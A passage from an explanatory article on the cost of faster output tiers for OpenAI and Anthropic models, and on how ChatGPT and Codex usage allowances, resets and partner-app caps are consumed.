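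Using a smaller model saves the most money when it is good enough for the task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists GPT-6 Luna, which is meant for everyday work at scale, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The example task would cost about one cent on Luna, 120 times less than on GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast. It would cost 11 cents on the Standard mode of GPT-6.1 Terra, the model between Luna and Sol.

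For some tasks, the choice is between a better model and a faster one. The example task costs $0.88 on GPT-6.2 Astra at Standard speed. GPT-6.2 Sol on Ultrafast is cheaper until the end of February, at $0.66, and more expensive after that, at $1.32. If Sol's first attempt fails, rerunning the task uses up most of the time saved.

### Testing OpenAI's suggested uses

When OpenAI previewed Ultrafast in August, it suggested uses including incident response, voice customer support, live research, finance and commerce. The preview ran at up to 750 tokens per second, so customers on today's 300 tokens per second should expect slower output than early testers got.

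Incident response is the strongest case for paying for more speed, because engineers are waiting and every minute of an outage costs money. Yet the price per hour saved is high, because the model reads far more than it writes. For example, if GPT-6.1 Sol reads 200,000 tokens of logs and writes 6,000, Ultrafast raises the cost from $0.46 to $2.76 and saves 100 seconds, or about $83 per hour saved. That is expensive for one developer but trivial for a company whose shop is offline. If the log searches take ten minutes, the company should speed those up too.

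Callers notice even a short silence in a voice conversation, and Ultrafast shortens the silence while the model reasons before answering. If the model generates 500 reasoning tokens first, the caller waits 10 seconds on Standard and less than 2 on Ultrafast. Streaming the spoken answer faster doesn't help, because speech at 150 words a minute uses only about 3.4 tokens per second. At a lower effort, the model might need only 50 reasoning tokens, which take one second on Standard, so Ultrafast is worth paying for mainly on questions that are too hard for low effort. It can't shorten other delays, such as a slow database lookup for an order.

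For live research, OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let teams that now run experiments overnight fit several rounds into a workday. This depends on how much of each run is spent on generation. If generation takes up 90% of a 10-hour run, generating six times as fast shortens the run to 2.5 hours, and a team could do three in a day. If generation takes up 30% and the rest is other computation, the run still takes 7.5 hours, and the team would do better to leave it running overnight at the Standard price.

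The choice is less clear in finance and commerce. A bank may need to assess a transaction before it releases the money, and an online shopper may leave if an answer takes too long. But banks and shops also handle huge numbers of small requests, and many, such as checking whether a product is in stock, need little reasoning. Luna on Standard would probably be fast enough for most of these. The business could send only the difficult cases to Sol, and use Ultrafast only when those cases are urgent.

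### Anthropic's fast mode

Anthropic also sells faster output from the same model. In mid-2026, its *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 waitlist* described a mode, still in research preview, that produced output tokens 2.5 times as fast with the same intelligence. Developers who had enabled extra usage could use it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Customers of Anthropic's developer platform had to ask an account manager or join a waitlist.

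Anthropic charged more for speed, at least on an earlier model. According to *Codex fast mode vs Claude fast mode*, the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 ran at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for 6 times the price, billed as extra usage from the first token. OpenAI's Fast tier also runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed in the API, but for twice the price. For 6 times the price, OpenAI now offers up to 6 times the speed with Ultrafast. Subscribers to the $500 Pro plan can also spend their included usage on Ultrafast before paying for credits.

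According to Willison, the two companies' best public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens at ordinary speed. A customer choosing between them would learn more from timing both on their own work than from either company's speed multiple.

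## What faster output does to a usage allowance, in ChatGPT and partner apps

The October 5 speed increase also applied in other companies' apps when people used them through a ChatGPT plan. Faster output doesn't make a task use more of the plan's allowance, but someone who keeps a model working continuously reaches the limit sooner.

### How a partner app uses a ChatGPT plan

Coding agents such as OpenCode, Pi, Amp and Devin can run OpenAI's models on a user's ChatGPT plan, so the user doesn't have to pay for the API. To connect one, the user first signs in to the app with a ChatGPT account, which gives the app their name, email address and profile picture. The app can then ask separately to use the plan's allowance, and the user can refuse and stay signed in. According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, sharing the allowance doesn't let the app see the user's ChatGPT conversations or memory.

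Once the user agrees to share, the app's requests count against the plan. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* explains that connecting a tool does not create a separate allowance, so work in Amp leaves less for Codex.

Partner apps got faster without an update because the models run on OpenAI's servers. According to documentation from Docker, a developer tools company, Docker's agent sends requests to the Codex servers when a user signs in with ChatGPT. Pi did the same in a test WorkOS ran in August. If a user connects such an app with an API key instead, it uses the API, which the October 5 announcement did not cover.

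Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, added the ChatGPT option in May and promised users the same usage they get in Codex. According to Codex Resets, Devin added support for personal plans on October 9, four days after the speed increase, for Go, Plus and Pro subscribers.

A user can set a weekly limit on how much of the allowance each connected app can use. The limit doesn't add to the allowance, and it probably doesn't reserve any of it for the app, so if a user caps Devin at a fifth of the week's allowance and then uses the whole allowance in Codex, none is left for Devin. With faster output, an app also reaches its cap sooner. A cap that allowed two hours of continuous generation at 30 tokens per second allows 72 minutes at 50.

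### Usage per task and usage per hour

OpenAI meters Work and Codex by tokens, not by time. Its published rates for Business and Enterprise customers using GPT-6.1 Sol are 50 credits per million input tokens, 2.5 per million cached input tokens and 250 per million output tokens. A coding task with 50,000 uncached input tokens and 12,000 output tokens therefore uses 5.5 credits, whether the output streams at 30 or 50 tokens per second. However, OpenAI charges a higher rate for Fast and Ultrafast.

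Usage per hour rises with speed. Suppose an allowance covers 10 hours of continuous generation at 30 tokens per second, or 1.08 million output tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the same allowance lasts 6 hours. If the true increase was 50%, from 30 to 45 tokens per second, it lasts 6 hours and 40 minutes.

In real work, pauses for tools reduce the effect. For example, the coding task took 600 seconds at the old speed and takes 440 at the new one. An allowance for 60 such tasks still covers all of them, but it now lasts 7 hours and 20 minutes of back-to-back work instead of 10 hours.

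People who give Codex a fixed amount of work each day should use the same amount of their allowance as before. Those who start another task as soon as one finishes will run out earlier in the week. Because faster output means less waiting, developers may also ask for a second version or an extra round of checks, and those extra requests use more of the allowance.

Sottiaux did not say in the announcement whether OpenAI changed the limits along with the speed. To make the allowance in the first example last 10 hours at 50 tokens per second, OpenAI would have had to raise it by two thirds.

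### Five-hour and weekly limits

ChatGPT plans can have two limits on Work and Codex, one for a five-hour window and one for a week. Where both apply, a subscriber needs allowance left in both to continue. The five-hour window starts with the first message after the previous window ends.

OpenAI removed the five-hour limit after it released GPT-5.6, then restored it for Plus subscribers on August 25. According to Gangwar (2026) in *Bad news*, OpenAI's reason was to manage its computing resources while keeping weekly usage generous. The three Pro plans have a weekly allowance but no five-hour limit. Enterprise and Edu workspaces on credit-based pricing have no fixed limits and pay for what they use.

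OpenAI gives these estimates of how many messages fit in a five-hour window on Plus and Standard Business, for tasks that run on the user's own computer:

| Model | Messages per five hours |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5–45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15–160 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15–150 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350–3,000 |

The ranges are wide because a message can be a one-line question or the start of a long programming job. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the top of the range is nearly 11 times the bottom, so a heavy message uses about 11 times as much allowance as a light one. OpenAI doesn't guarantee these numbers, and a subscriber may reach the weekly limit first.

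Astra costs five times as much per token as Sol, but its message range is only about three to three and a half times lower. Astra may need fewer tokens per message, which would fit OpenAI's claims about its efficiency.

Under the five-hour limit, faster output can mean a longer wait for the next window. Suppose a Plus subscriber sends Sol 15 heavy tasks in a row, the low end of the range. At the old speed, each task took 10 minutes, so the subscriber finished in 2 hours and 30 minutes and waited another 2 hours and 30 minutes for the next window. At the new speed, the tasks take 1 hour and 50 minutes and the wait is 3 hours and 10 minutes. The results arrive 40 minutes earlier, but the subscriber gets no more work done per window.

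A partner app can also use up a five-hour window without reaching its own weekly cap. The subscriber would then have to wait before using Codex, even with plenty of weekly allowance left.

### Banked, automatic and purchased resets

OpenAI offers three kinds of reset, and they differ mainly in who decides when to use them.

| Reset | How it starts | What it refreshes | Can the user save it? |
|---|---|---|---|
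| Banked | The user applies it in Settings → Usage | The limits it covers; a full reset covers both windows | Yes, until it expires |
| Automatic | OpenAI applies it | The limits named in the announcement | No |
| Purchased | It takes effect once payment succeeds | Both windows | No |

A reset restores the part of the weekly allowance that a subscriber has already used, so the automatic resets in Sottiaux's 28-day series helped heavy users most. A banked reset is usually more valuable because the subscriber can save it until the allowance has run out.

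Plus and Pro subscribers in some countries can buy resets. OpenAI says buying one restarts the weekly allowance and replaces the old reset date. The new week begins with the first request after the purchase. A subscriber who runs out on day two and buys a reset gets the next allowance five days early. One who runs out on day six gets it only one day early, so the purchase is much less useful.

Buying credits doesn't change the reset date, so it is a better choice for someone who needs to finish one small task on day six.

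### Other changes that affected how far an allowance went

Three changes in the two weeks after the speed increase also affected usage. One was an increase in GPT-6.1 Sol's default context from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens on October 11. Calls late in a long task now use more credits because the agent resends a longer conversation each time. At the published credit rates, a call with 400,000 cached tokens uses 1 credit for that input, compared with at most 0.68 under the old default. Twenty such calls use 20 credits for cached input, while 12,000 output tokens use only 3.

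The larger context can also save allowance, because the model condenses less and so is less likely to lose a detail and have to reread files. Tasks that never reach 272,000 tokens aren't affected either way.

On October 16, OpenAI began keeping cached context longer and sending more requests to machines that already had it. For GPT-6.1 Sol, cached input costs a twentieth as much as new input. If a developer returns to a 400,000-token conversation after lunch, the next call uses 1 credit for input if the cache is still there and 20 if it has expired. The extra 19 credits would pay for 76,000 output tokens, or about 25 minutes of generation at 50 tokens per second.

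The same update let subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task, reuse the agent's cached context. Four subagents that each read the same 100,000 tokens would use 20 credits without a cache and 1 credit with one. OpenAI has not said how often its caches worked before or after the change, so the average saving is unknown.

The October 15 fix for capacity errors reduces the allowance wasted on failed tasks. But a task that used to stop overnight may now resume automatically and use allowance until morning.

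Some Pro subscribers also had their allowance cut that month. In late September, OpenAI lowered the allowance for new subscriptions to the $200 plan, citing more efficient models, but eligible existing subscribers kept the old allowance until October 29. If those existing subscribers ran out sooner in November, they could easily have blamed the faster output rather than the cut.

A billing correction may also have made allowances run out sooner in November. Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT Usage Limits Now Run Out Faster on GPT-6.2*, reports that OpenAI fixed a metering mistake and that limits now run out 40% faster on Astra. The report comes from a small technology site, and the percentage is ambiguous. An allowance that used to last 10 hours would last about 7 hours if usage per hour rose by 40%, or 6 hours if the duration fell by 40%.

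### The shared allowance from December

In a larger change, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers will get one allowance for both ChatGPT and Codex, measured in tokens, starting in December (*OpenAI's Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*). Chats with the Instant model don't count toward it. OpenAI expects most users won't have to wait for resets more often than before.

Nobody could check that expectation in advance because OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the new limits (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*). OpenAI first tested the shared allowance with selected Pro subscribers, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*.

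A TechRadar headline quotes one user's early complaint: *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* At that pace, the allowance would run out in 28 minutes. One complaint is weak evidence about typical use, but it shows how quickly a demanding task can use up a token-based allowance.

Token metering also means that an ordinary chat message uses more of the allowance when it triggers more reasoning. Under OpenAI's credit rates for Business and Enterprise, by contrast, a chat message to GPT-6 uses 10 credits whether the effort is medium, high or extra high.

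### Making an allowance last

Before a long task, a subscriber can check the remaining allowance and reset times under Settings → Usage, or by typing "/status" in the command-line version of Codex. If a subscriber reaches the limit during a turn, Codex can usually finish that turn, subject to fair-use limits (OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*). A single long request is therefore less likely to stop halfway than a job that needs several messages.

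When the allowance runs out, Work and Codex can automatically start spending a user's credit balance. OpenAI warns that a saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" does not prevent this. If several tasks are running at once, the balance can go negative, and the next purchase first covers the shortfall.

A low weekly cap makes sense for partner apps at first, and users can raise it after seeing what a typical task uses. Permission to spend purchased credits is separate from permission to use the allowance and is off by default. A user who leaves it off can't get an unexpected credit charge from a partner app.

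Lowering the reasoning effort saves allowance on every task, and OpenAI says higher effort does not always give a better result. Switching to a model that uses less allowance makes the remainder last longer, but it doesn't restore what the subscriber has already used. The highest setting, Ultra, needs particular care because it uses maximum reasoning and can also start additional agents.

Running agents in parallel can use up an allowance much faster than the October speed increase did. Four agents that each generate 50 tokens per second produce 200 together, so the allowance that lasted one agent 6 hours lasts four agents 90 minutes. In the Codex desktop app, the list of top chats includes subagents' usage in each chat's total. OpenAI says the usage history on Enterprise and Edu plans also separates new input, cached input and output. A user can therefore tell whether a task used a lot of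 the allowance because the model wrote too much or because it kept rereading a long conversation.
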